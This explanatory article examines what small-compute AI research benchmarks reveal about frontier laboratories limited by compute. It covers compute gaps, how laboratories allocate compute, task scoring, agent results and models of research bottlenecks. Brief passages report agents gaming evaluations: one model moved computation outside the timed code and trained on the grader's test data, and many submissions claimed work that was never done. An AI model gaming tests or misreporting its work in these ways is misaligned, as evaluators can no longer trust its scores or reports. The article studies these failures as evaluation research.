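# What small-compute AI research benchmarks show about research limited by large training runs

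## Research on one GPU and research at a frontier laboratory

Small-compute AI research benchmarks test AI systems on machine-learning research with a small hardware budget. The system is an agent, meaning a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again without a person directing each step. Evaluators give it a small-compute task, which is a research or engineering problem such as making a small language model train faster. The agent gets one or a few graphics processors and some hours, or at most about a day, to work on it. Evaluators then score the result, often against what human experts achieved under the same limits.

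The tasks are small so that evaluators can afford to repeat them many times, try each new model on them and pay human researchers to attempt the same problems. But people are interested in the scores mainly for what they might imply about research at the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At these companies, a single training run can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months, and experiments to test new ideas have to share the remaining processors.

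### Compute, runs and what research needs them for

Computation, or compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does very many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point, has a top speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format common in training. No training program sustains that speed, because chips spend part of each second waiting for data from memory or from one another. The fraction of the top speed that a program reaches is its utilisation. Since companies rent and schedule chips by time, researchers also count in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether or not it is computing.

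In a training run, software adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits its training data well. For a language model, the longest stage is usually pretraining, on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Later stages use curated data, examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. A frontier training run is the main run that produces one of the most capable models of its time.

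No company can afford to test every idea in a full-size training run, so researchers make proxy runs. They train one small model with a proposed change and another without it, then use the difference to predict the change's effect at full size. The problem of scale transfer is whether a change that helps the small model still helps at full size, and by how much.

Research needs compute for three purposes. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas and training compute for the final run, which produces the model that the company releases. A newer purpose is running AI agents that do research, which takes inference compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as separate inputs in its model of AI progress. Training compute raises an AI model's capabilities directly, while the other two do so indirectly, by helping researchers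 find better algorithms.

In practice, all three use the same chips, which also serve customers. Anthropic's IPO filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Time that a chip spends running an AI researcher is therefore unavailable for the experiment the researcher has proposed.

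### The size gap

An H100 running at about 40% utilisation does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 14 million times what the H100 does in a day, so a single H100 would need about 40,000 years to do the same work.

A task with a larger compute budget narrows the gap only a little. A server with eight H100s running for 12 hours supplies 96 GPU-hours and does about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 3.6 million times as much compute.

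Forty per cent utilisation is fairly optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same top speed but slower memory and connections. Utilisation can also be estimated for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used to develop it. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on 6 trillion tokens took 1.05 million H100-hours. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six FLOP per parameter per token, so the run required about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 31% of its top speed. If the one-GPU task ran at that rate, Grok 4's training would have used about 19 million times as much compute.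 An agent's own small experiments may well use the chip even less efficiently, since the chip can sit idle while the agent writes code.

Comparing the small task with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, requires no assumption about utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That multiplies out to between 3.6 million and 16.5 million GPU-days, compared with one GPU-day for the small task. The figure for Grok 4 is roughly similar in size.

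| Run | H100-hours | Multiple of one GPU for a day |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a day | 24 | 1 |
| Eight GPUs for 12 hours | 96 | 4 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining only | 1.05 million | 44,000 |
| An experiment 1% the size of Grok 4's training | 3.5 million | 145,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86 to 396 million | 3.6 to 16.5 million |
| Grok 4, at 40% utilisation | 350 million | 14 million |

The fourth row represents a near-frontier experiment, which uses a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the compute of a frontier training run. Such experiments are often the central issue in the debate about automated research. Even 1% of Grok 4's training is far beyond the hardware in a small-compute task, since it would occupy 1,450 H100s for 100 days, or the eight-GPU server for about 50 years.

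The gap to the largest runs of late 2026 has probably grown, but its size is uncertain because Grok 4 is no longer a recent model and developers of closed models usually do not disclose how much compute they used. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Bigger budgets do not automatically lead to bigger final runs, however. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 broke that pattern and used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI article.

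The ratio of 14 million can also mislead because it compares a small task with the final product of frontier research, while researchers spend most of their time on the experiments that come before it. If most of those experiments were small, the benchmarks would resemble the real work much more closely than the ratio suggests. The comparison therefore depends partly on how laboratories divide their compute.

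### Where a laboratory's research compute goes

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch took three figures from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, amortised over several years. It assumed that the amortisation ran over two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the training figure to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D). It separately estimated that the final runs of the models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 would have cost about $500 million at cloud prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. That is roughly 10% of the R&D total, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million.

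The estimate is uncertain because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between "training" and "research", so the estimate combines the two. The training figure in a company's accounts may also cover much more than final runs. OpenAI's training budget was about six times the estimated cost of its final runs, so most of what it booked as training must have been something else.

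To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu studied two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both publish most of their models, which makes the cost of final training runs easier to estimate. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the final runs of the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes R&D spending on those models.

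These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of crashes, debugging and idle time between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP performed than of the money spent.

The Olmo 3 figure is the most reliable of these because it was measured directly, although it describes a non-profit institute with a much smaller budget. The model family took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 1.49 million went into the final runs. Morrison and colleagues class the other 82.2% as development, which covers searches for good training settings, tests of different data mixtures, failed runs, and ablations (runs that leave out or change one ingredient to see what it contributes). Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, where the final runs are large, 97.5% for mid-training and data mixing, and more than 90% in every later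 stage. An earlier accounting of models with a simpler, pretraining-centred recipe found only about 50%. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, since each one needs its own experiments.

The finding that final runs take a minority of research compute holds across four developers of very different size and by two different methods. The remaining 80% or 90% includes more than experiment compute in the strict sense. Denain and Wu also count the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to train on), basic research, and models that a company trains and never releases. Synthetic data can take a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team used another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip to produce it, and the 82.2% leaves out those hours.

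According to Anthropic's filing, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The filing does not show how much went to each.

Part of a frontier laboratory's computing budget pays for AI systems that do research work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of its model Claude first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026, and that it rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Both figures are based on customer prices and cover the whole company, including sales and operations. The chips behind the usage cost much less. Tom's Hardware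 estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its models. Even so, at that rate of growth, running AI workers starts to compete seriously with experiments for the same hardware.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company might eventually use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and only 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers. There is little to check this forecast against. Cunningham and colleagues list how laboratories divide R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in the subject. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, begins to address this gap by including compute allocation among three measures that the company wants to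 share with the public.

### How large the experiments are

None of these estimates gives the size of individual experiments, which matters more than the totals for judging small-compute tasks. For example, the 2.79 million GPU-hours that the Olmo 3 team used to develop its pretraining would cover about two and a half complete pretraining runs of the 32-billion-parameter model, or 116,000 experiments that each use one GPU for a day. The actual mix of experiments surely lies somewhere between these extremes.

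OpenAI's budget leaves even more room for experiments. In 2024, it spent an estimated $4.5 billion or so of its R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs. If all of that went to experiments, at $2 per H100-hour, OpenAI could have run more than 90 million the size of a one-GPU task, or about 650 at 1% of Grok 4's size. The same money would have covered nine more rounds of final runs as expensive as those behind the models it released.

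In a laboratory that learns mainly from many small runs, researchers' daily work resembles a small-compute task, and an agent that excels at such tasks could take over much of it. In a laboratory that learns mainly from a few hundred large runs, most of the skill lies in deciding what to include in each run and in interpreting results that are too expensive to repeat. An agent working for a day on one GPU has little chance to show either skill. Most likely, laboratories do both, testing ideas in many small runs and moving the promising ones to larger runs. How much of the work such an agent could take over would then depend on the proportion of small to large runs and on the stage at which most ideas fail.

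### From a small score to a fast laboratory

Is skill in small-compute research evidence about progress at frontier scale? Progress here means mainly gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this is itself a small-scale measure, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to the largest models.

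A high benchmark score implies faster frontier research only if four assumptions hold. The score has to reflect a general ability to find improvements, not just familiarity with a particular kind of puzzle. The improvements have to work in large training runs as well as small ones. Since some will not, the agents have to be good at choosing which ideas deserve a larger, more expensive test. And additional research labour (the thinking, coding and analysis that people or AI systems contribute) has to help even when the number of chips stays the same. A benchmark score is direct evidence for the first assumption and much weaker evidence for the others.

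Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If it gave 35% of them to experiments, as in the AI 2027 projection, it could complete roughly 217 million one-GPU-day experiments in a year, more than any human staff could design or read. If small experiments are enough to discover what works in a frontier model, research is limited by a shortage of people, and agents that can do such research cheaply would end that shortage. Progress might then speed up a great deal without any new hardware.

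The same chips could complete only about 1,500 experiments a year at 1% of the size of Grok 4's training run, and fewer at 1% of a larger frontier run. If smaller experiments don't give trustworthy answers, a million tireless researchers would have to wait for the same 1,500 results as the present staff, although they could choose better experiments, write more efficient code and learn more from each result. More thinking could only partly get around the limit set by the number of chips. Economists who study whether AI could bring about a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from AI that improves AI software without additional hardware, disagree mainly about how tight that limit is.

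## What small-compute research tasks contain and how agents score

Whether a benchmark score reflects a general ability to find improvements depends on what the tasks require. In most small-compute tasks, evaluators choose a working machine-learning project, often the code behind a published paper, and a measure of success. An agent then tries to improve the project on that measure.

### Why evaluators keep the tasks small

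Agents' results vary so much between attempts that evaluators need several attempts to get a meaningful average. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on a task about teaching an image classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones. The best run reached 80% accuracy, but the average was 31%.

A benchmark needs more compute as the number of attempts grows. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 combinations of model and settings on ten tasks, for a total of 290 attempts. Each attempt could use one GPU for up to 16 hours before scoring, so together they used at most 4,640 GPU-hours. If each attempt had included one experiment using 1% of Grok 4's training compute, the study would have used almost three times as much compute as training Grok 4.

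Other researchers can also afford to repeat a small test. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running its 140 tasks takes 704.7 H100-hours, or about $1,400 at $2 per hour. Its 30-task version takes 99.2 H100-hours, roughly a day on four H100s.

Short tasks make it possible to hire people for comparison. One example is RE-Bench, which *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a test against human experts with the same time budget. Many newer benchmarks use published methods as the human standard instead. This saves the cost of hiring experts, but the comparison is less even because the researchers behind a published method probably spent far longer than a day on it.

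The need for small tasks also affects which research gets into a benchmark. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers from leading conferences in 2025 and removed those without public code and data, and those whose experiments needed a GPU with more than 24 GB of memory. That left 90 papers, from which they chose five by hand. This filtering excludes research that requires a cluster, however important it may be to a frontier laboratory.

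### One task from prompt to score

Chi and colleagues print the full instructions for one of their tasks, in which the agent receives the code of a research project that trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The project uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

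The agent's goal is to raise the share of puzzles that the model solves. The instructions include two reference results: the model solves 60 of 512 test puzzles (11.7%) before the project's training and 87 (17.0%) after it. The agent may rewrite any of the training code, including the reward, the generation of practice puzzles and the learning method. It may not change the scoring program, import puzzles or solutions from elsewhere, or train on the test puzzles.

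The agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU. During that time it can edit the code, start training runs and measure the results on a public set of puzzles any number of times. It then submits its code changes. Any model it trained is discarded, so the changes have to work without the agent there to correct them.

The evaluators apply the changes to a fresh copy of the project and let it train for up to 12 hours. They test the last three saved versions of the model on the 512 hidden puzzles and keep the best result. To make different tasks comparable, they convert each result to a common scale. If *b* is the result of the original code, *x* the agent's result and *x\** the best possible result, then for any *x* above *b*:

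score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (*x* − *b*) / (*x\** − *b*)

Matching the original code earns 0.1, a perfect result earns 1, and results worse than the original code's fall between 0 and 0.1. One submission by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a model that solved 54.9% of the puzzles, compared with 17.0% for the original code, so its score was 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.549 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.170), or 0.51.

Five of the 29 combinations solved every puzzle. The successful agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many puzzles, computed the best move at each step and trained the model to copy it. This improved the learning method, but it relied on a program that can work out the best moves in Sokoban, and nobody has such a program for most of what a frontier laboratory wants its models to learn.

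The comparison with the original code also slightly favors the agents. That code had the same 12-hour limit but finished training in 46 minutes, so an agent might improve on its result just by training longer.

### Agents against published methods

ResearchGym, which appeared in February 2026, tests whether an agent can invent a method as good as one that researchers have already published. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers and kept each one's data, scoring code and baselines (the older methods the paper tried to improve on). They removed the paper's own method and blocked web pages that described it. The agent had 12 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, and $10 to spend on GPT-5.

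The agent beat the strongest baseline in only 1 of 15 runs. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to another dataset or setting. The successful run concerned methods for explaining a model's predictions about time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, above the withheld method's 0.463, but did worse than the baseline on a second measure.

To find out whether the agent lacked ideas or struggled to carry them out, the researchers gave it a short description of the withheld method in some extra runs. It still did not beat the baselines. In one case, the agent described the method correctly in its plan, but the program meant to generate extra training data never produced any. Execution was apparently the larger obstacle. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with 24 hours and $20 each, had similar difficulties.

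MLS-Bench, from May 2026, has narrower tasks and a finer scale. In each task, the agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimiser (the rule that updates a model's parameters). The agent can read the code of at least three human methods, including the strongest that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. The benchmark fixes the rest of the system and limits the model's size so that agents can't raise their scores by making it bigger.

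The worst human method gets 0 on each measure and the best gets 0.5. For a measure with no upper limit, a result *x* gets

*s* = 2 / (1 + 3^(−*d*)) − 1, where *d* = (*x* − worst) / (best − worst).

An agent that beats the worst method by twice as much as the best method does has *d* = 2 and scores 0.8. Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets, and the task score is their geometric mean, so one weak setting lowers the whole score. For example, a method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 gets 0.42 for the task. This is why even the best human methods average less than 50 out of 100.

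The best human methods averaged 42.6. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9 and GPT-5.4 with 27.8. However, Claude Opus 4.6 outscored the human methods in robotics and in optimisation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched them on the 18 language-model tasks, scoring 43.8 to their 43.7.

Newer models do better on related tests. In October 2026, Mang and colleagues reported results on 48 computer-science tasks, each made by deleting a paper's main contribution from its code. Agents had five hours to write a replacement. In 58% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 met the pass marks on every measure and hidden test case. The pass marks are based on the original code's performance. On 16 of the 48 tasks, no agent passed. The 58% is not comparable with ResearchGym's 1 in 15, partly because many of the tasks are outside machine learning. The agents also had more guidance,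 since the rest of the code still named and used the deleted functions.

*Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) comes closer to the work of an AI laboratory. It compares agents' submissions with human-built systems on the same hardware. In pretraining, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity of 12.77, against 14.17 for a baseline from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 Sol and the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat the baseline too. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also beat SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, on income per GPU-hour. Agents can therefore improve on good human work, despite what the results of early 2026 may have suggested, though a pretraining recipe that is better at the size tested may not remain better in a larger run.

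*Infrathon* (2026), another November benchmark, also tests performance engineering. It has 25 tasks on making AI software run more efficiently on H100s, and agents get 12 or 24 hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 won 17 tasks and GPT-6 Astra won six, but these wins are over other models, not people.

### What agents change to get their scores

Agents can raise a score by finding a better method or by adjusting an existing one. To study the difference, Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes in each submission into two groups in August 2026. Some changes affect how a training run proceeds, such as its length or learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters). Others affect how the trained model learns, such as the objective, the update rule or the training data.

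Of the 263 submissions that the language model could classify, 141 changed only how the run proceeded and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learned and averaged 0.226. Without Sokoban, where imitation learning produced the perfect scores, the averages are closer, at 0.128 and 0.182.

Stronger models tried changing the learning procedure more often and might have scored higher anyway, so we can't conclude from the gap that these changes caused the higher scores. But the changes also went with higher scores within four of the five models compared, so differences between models are unlikely to explain all of the gap.

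Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of the six models, 0.250, but without Sokoban its average would be about 0.205. Agents also did well at pruning, which means removing parameters from a trained model to make it smaller. The original code prunes once and does no further training. One agent added a stage in which the pruned model learned from the full one, and perplexity improved from 53.4 to about 13. Most of that gain may have come from the extra training and not from a better way to prune.

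Agents improved little on supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in developing language models in which the model is trained on examples of good answers. The best of the 29 combinations raised the pass rate on programming problems from 12.7% to 13.8%. Across the whole benchmark, 124 of 290 attempts scored below the original code.

Agents also explored a narrow range of ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the image-classification task and found that all of them used the same basic recipe under different names. Experts who assessed submissions for Lyu and colleagues mostly saw combinations of the human methods the agents had been shown. Such recombination can be useful, and much human research works the same way, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that an agent could find an improvement where no good examples exist.

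### Tasks on eight GPUs

Some benchmarks provide a whole server instead of one GPU. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, for 12 hours. The agents tried to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, in fields from astronomy to genomics. In results published in October 2026, at least one agent improved on the published model in every benchmark. The average gain was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.4% for GPT-5.4.

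Most gains came from familiar engineering. In a task about detecting cones on Mars, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the detection model with another well-known one and raised average precision from 16.5 to 30.4. Some agents left much of the hardware unused. GPT-5.4 typically committed early to one long script and waited for it to finish.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also from October, gave agents more freedom. Scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and quantum computing, and nine agents tried to carry out each study and write it up. Six of the studies came with eight H200 GPUs, and none had a time limit.

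None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and a single unmet condition disqualifies a submission. 114 submissions failed the honesty checks, often because the paper did not match the code or claimed work the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra had the best result of any agent, meeting 84% of the conditions specific to the research and passing the honesty checks on 11 of 15 papers. But GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions, which makes its lead somewhat less convincing.

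An eight-GPU server makes larger models and parallel experiments possible, but it hardly narrows the gap to frontier training. Training Grok 4 took 3.6 million times as much compute as a 12-hour task on such a server. In the study without a time limit, the slowest agent's median run took 19.5 hours, which on eight GPUs would be 156 GPU-hours, or less than one two-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. Individual experiments can be much smaller than a whole run. The models in Zhong and colleagues' tasks take between one minute and 4.5 hours to train once on a single H200.

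### Token budget and GPU budget

During a task, an agent has a GPU budget for experiments and a token budget for reading, reasoning and coding. In a laboratory, these correspond to experiment compute and inference compute. If an agent scores badly because it ran out of tokens, the laboratory could improve its results by giving it more inference compute. A shortage of GPU time is much closer to the problem in compute-limited research.

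The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

More tokens do not help on every task. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents could check their own work, for example by running code, and suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is slow or noisy. Its tests did not include AI research, where an agent can run its code and see a score, but training takes time and results vary by chance.

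Research benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether agents would score higher with more time or more attempts. With GPT-5, Garikaparthi and colleagues found that progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the best runs. Lyu and colleagues set tighter limits of 20 actions, three tests and a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 28.1 at its first test to 36.0 at its final submission, so the limits may well have lowered its score. But when the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more attempts on some quick tasks, the gains soon levelled off.

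Chi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that spending more on the agent can raise scores when the GPU budget is fixed. They varied the reasoning effort of three GPT-5.6 models. From the lowest setting to the highest, the median cost of exploration rose from $1.69 to $34.60 per task, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.204. The median number of evaluations within the four hours also rose, from 4 to 16, so it is hard to separate the effect of more reasoning from that of more active GPU use.

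Agents sometimes stop before either budget runs out. In PostTrainBench, they have ten hours on one H100 to improve a language model that has only had pretraining. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by staff at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that some agents stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher. Better instructions can also raise scores. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 guidance on generating ideas and managing experiments, its average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% on the same hardware.

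Low scores caused by small token budgets, early stopping or poor instructions are therefore weak evidence of the best an agent could do with one GPU. The amount spent can even change which agent looks strongest. In tests by Mang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led when the budget per run was very small, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the highest budgets.

### What the tasks leave out

Larger token budgets would not add the parts of frontier research that arise only with many machines or over long periods. Hardware failure is one example. If a GPU fails once every five years on average, a 12-hour task on one GPU has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of a failure, while a run on 40,000 GPUs, the low estimate for GPT-4.5, would have about 22 failures a day. An agent could do well on every small-compute task without having to keep such a run going.

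Agents in these benchmarks also have their hardware to themselves, so leaving a GPU idle doesn't delay anyone else's experiment. In a laboratory, researchers have to persuade others that their experiment is worth running, and a bad choice wastes compute that a colleague could have used.

| Research activity | Do the tasks exercise it? | What they include or omit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and changing existing code | Yes | Agents start from a working project in most of the benchmarks |
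| Running and debugging short experiments | Yes | Runs last from minutes to hours |
| Adjusting training settings | Yes | Many gains come from this |
| Making AI software run faster | Yes | The tasks in *Infrathon* and the serving task in *Singularity-Bench* |
| Inventing a method | Partly | Agents may try, but usually combine or adjust known methods |
| Writing up results honestly | Partly | Lee and colleagues require a full paper; most benchmarks need only code or a model |
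| Dividing compute between small and large experiments | Rarely | Lyu and colleagues test this in a separate experiment with small models |
| Choosing a research question | Rarely | Evaluators normally set the goal and the measure of success |
| Predicting the result of a frontier training run | No | The final test is also small |
| Managing a run that lasts weeks | No | Most tasks end within a day |
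| Recovering from failures across a large cluster | No | Agents use at most one server in the tasks with a stated GPU count |
| Competing with colleagues for machines | No | Each agent has its own hardware allowance |

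## What follows from a high or low score on a small task

The inference from a high score to faster frontier research rests on four premises:

1. Agents have the skill that the task tests.
2. Frontier research uses that skill.
3. Frontier laboratories have too little of the skill for the compute they own, so more of it would get more out of the same chips.
4. What agents find in small experiments also helps in large training runs.

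An excellent programmer adds little to a laboratory where finished programs are already queued for GPUs, or where improvements found in small models disappear in larger ones.

Evaluators have to check how an agent got its score even to establish that it has the tested skill. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two new kinds of cheating by its model Claude Mythos Preview. In a task to speed up language-model training, the model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic left these attempts out of the final scores.

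It is harder to tell from outside a laboratory whether frontier research uses the skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents, working on their own, completed 79% of the company's real tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for running and serving models. The 25% is surprisingly low, because agents did well at similar work in *Singularity-Bench*. The two measures are not equivalent, but the gap suggests that success on a benchmark does not carry over directly to a company's own code. One reason may be that a benchmark has an exactly defined goal, while researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

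A small test may overvalue a bad idea, but it may also undervalue a good one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some innovations have a greater effect at larger training scales.

### From skill to faster progress

The strongest conclusion anyone could draw from a high score is that AI progress gets faster. Three weaker conclusions are that agents have a skill, that they save researchers' time, and that laboratories finish more experiments.

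A score alone can establish skill, but how much labour the skill saves depends on how much of the job it covers. METR's Kwa (2026), in a note that gives only his own view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that nothing else became faster. Under a standard economic formula, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. If AI also writes longer code for the same function, that factor could fall to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

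"Productivity" is ambiguous here. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview raised their productivity roughly fourfold on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether this figure means what it seems to. If staff would need four times as long to do their present tasks without AI, some of those may be tasks they would otherwise never have done. A company would gain far more if everyone thought, wrote and held meetings four times as fast. The author's guess for that kind of speed-up was about 1.55 times.

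*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. It also reports a rise in experiments, but cautions that additional compute, rather than additional labour, may explain part of the rise, and that more experiments do not necessarily mean more scientific progress.

The estimated gain shrinks again in the last step, from faster work to faster overall progress. Anthropic estimated in April that the fourfold gain its staff reported would speed up overall progress less than twofold, partly because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. The Redwood Research post estimates that a genuine fourfold speed-up of all work would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, since some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms.

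Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree much more about what it would take to double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, while Redwood Research estimates that a gain of only about 5.3-fold would be enough. METR later found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

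### Bottlenecks and expensive inputs

Much of the disagreement concerns whether compute is a bottleneck. An input is a bottleneck if more of it would raise output while more of the other inputs would not. Suppose that a laboratory's staff can prepare *L* experiments a week and its chips can run *E*. The number of completed experiments is then

*Y* = min(*L*, *E*).

If a laboratory has enough staff for 50 experiments (*L* = 50) but enough chips for only 20 (*E* = 20), it completes 20. Adding staff would not raise that number, but adding chips would. Once the chips can run more than 50 experiments, staff become the bottleneck.

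When one input takes up a large part of the budget, more of a cheaper one may still raise output. Economists measure an input's effect by its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory buys the cheapest combination of inputs for the output it wants, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. If such a laboratory spends 70% of its research budget on compute and 30% on labour, 10% more compute would raise its output by about 7%, and 10% more labour would raise it by about 3%.

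The large sums that laboratories spend on experiments show at most that the companies believe compute is valuable. They do not show that compute is a bottleneck, since cheap things can be bottlenecks too. For example, a missing cable can keep a whole cluster idle.

A laboratory with a true bottleneck could spend less on its other inputs without losing output. It would normally spend the savings on the scarce input until that input was no longer a bottleneck. Bottlenecks therefore last longest when money can't quickly buy more of the scarce input, which may well be true of chips and data centres.

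Kwa considers a case in which a researcher spends half their time on coding and half on all other work, and neither can replace the other at all. Even unlimited coding speed would then at most double output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since Anthropic reported eight times as much code, he concludes that the other work is not a strict bottleneck on coding. This assumes that the additional code is worth writing, and Kwa lists examples of barely useful code from METR, including a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

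### The same agents in two laboratories

If two laboratories each have 1,000 GPUs and an experiment takes ten GPUs for one day, each laboratory could run 100 experiments a day. One might have so few engineers that they prepare only 20 a day, which leaves 800 GPUs idle. The other might have plenty of engineers and a long queue of experiments waiting for GPUs.

Both laboratories now use the same agents, with the same benchmark scores, and the agents can prepare another 80 experiments a day at each. The understaffed laboratory goes from running 20 experiments a day to 100, while the crowded one still runs 100 and its queue grows faster. If the agents need 50 of each laboratory's GPUs, both laboratories run 95 experiments a day, which is five fewer than the crowded one ran without agents.

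Agents could still help the crowded laboratory by choosing better experiments or wasting less GPU time, but the evidence on these abilities is mixed. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested agents on simulated GPUs, and the median agent took 1.44 times as long as a comparison schedule to reach a supported answer, which would make the laboratory's queue worse. But the nine tasks overstate the problem because the researchers kept only those where waste persisted, and the comparison schedules used information about job lengths that the agents lacked.

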